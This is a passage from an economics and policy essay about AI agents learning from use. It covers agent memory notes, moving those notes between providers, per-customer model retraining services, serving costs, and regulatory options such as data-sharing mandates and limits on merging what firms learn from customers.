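The evidence so far comes from small models, single clients and notes kept outside the model. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested such notes in *Learning on the Job*, using a memory system that their own company makes. An agent attempted 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank four times each and wrote a short rule for future use after each attempt. When it learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without the memory. When it was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure, its success rate was 2.6 times the rate without memory, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. With Claude Sonnet 5 in place of the open-weight Mistral Large, corrections raised the rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

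The agents were repeating the same tasks, so a correction from one attempt came close to giving the answer for the next. In the first round, when every task was new, the system did no better than the agent without memory. The study is good evidence that a model can use notes about a problem it has seen, but it has little bearing on whether lessons from one job help with a different one, as the pooling argument requires.

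The experiment on moving the memory is more relevant to a restricted firm. When each model read the notes that the other had written, Mistral gained 22.4 percentage points and Claude 6.6. A customer that keeps its own notes in plain text can take them to another provider, unlike lessons stored in a model's weights, so much of Patel's lock-in disappears. R could win a customer from U and start with what U's model had learned there.

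Kongsilp's model did store its lessons in weights, in a small add-on. Its decline when it judged its own work also appeared in runs of up to a year, regardless of the add-on's design. Some other systems update weights from live use at larger scale. *CLaaS* (2026) describes one that collects an agent's work behind an ordinary chat interface and trains on it in the background. The start-up Trajectory sells a similar service. According to Inc. Russia, a client connects an open model to its work software, and the platform retrains the model on the results. Trajectory has 18 employees and raised $45 million at a $300 million valuation. Its clients include Nvidia and the legal AI firm Harvey. Each client improves its own model, so this is within-user learning, and R could offer it to engineering companies without collecting data from the public.

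Serving costs also favour such clients. Patel estimates that a provider uses its chips efficiently only if it runs more than about 2,400 requests at once on the same weights, so a private copy of the weights for one person could take over a hundred times as much computing power per answer. Large organisations generate enough requests to justify their own copy. They are also the customers whose data firms exclude from training by default, so as things stand, learning on the job is likely to arrive first where firms are least allowed to pool data.

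### Sharing user data, or not training on it

A regulator could try to shrink the loop by making firms share what they learn from users, as the US court ordered for part of Google's search data. Under the flattening curve, a firm that is behind would gain at most two months from this, and it would have gained most of that from its own users within half a year. Sharing would help much more if learning has no limit. In the example with two launches, the second firm would start with the first firm's six months of data and never fall 1.5 months behind. A rule that any firm opening a general assistant must share its logs would therefore remove the part of the first firm's advantage that a follower can't otherwise recover, but the first firm would keep its income.

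Shared logs would have to be recent, and they would still be worth less to the receiver than to the firm that collected them. A restricted firm could use only the technical conversations, after someone had separated them from the rest, because ordinary chats would teach its model about people. Hagiu and Wright's warning that free data weakens price competition also applies.

The other approach is to ban all training on conversations. F(N) then becomes zero for every firm, and in the second case above, the gap falls from two months to one. This rule is harder to check than a ban on general assistants, because outsiders can see whether a firm runs a chatbot but not what it trains on. A weaker rule that only requires consent might not change much. Patel expects firms to subsidise customers who allow training, especially on difficult and valuable work, and perhaps to keep their best models from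 customers who refuse.

A narrower rule would let a model learn from a customer for that customer's own use but forbid the firm to merge what it learned into the shared model. If anything would make the data loop unbounded, it is merging. Patel considers merging technically harder than updating one customer's copy but assumes that firms will eventually solve it. Firms would therefore give up less by accepting the rule now than after building products that depend on merging. The rule would not affect switching costs, so U could still charge its locked-in customers more and spend the money on chips.
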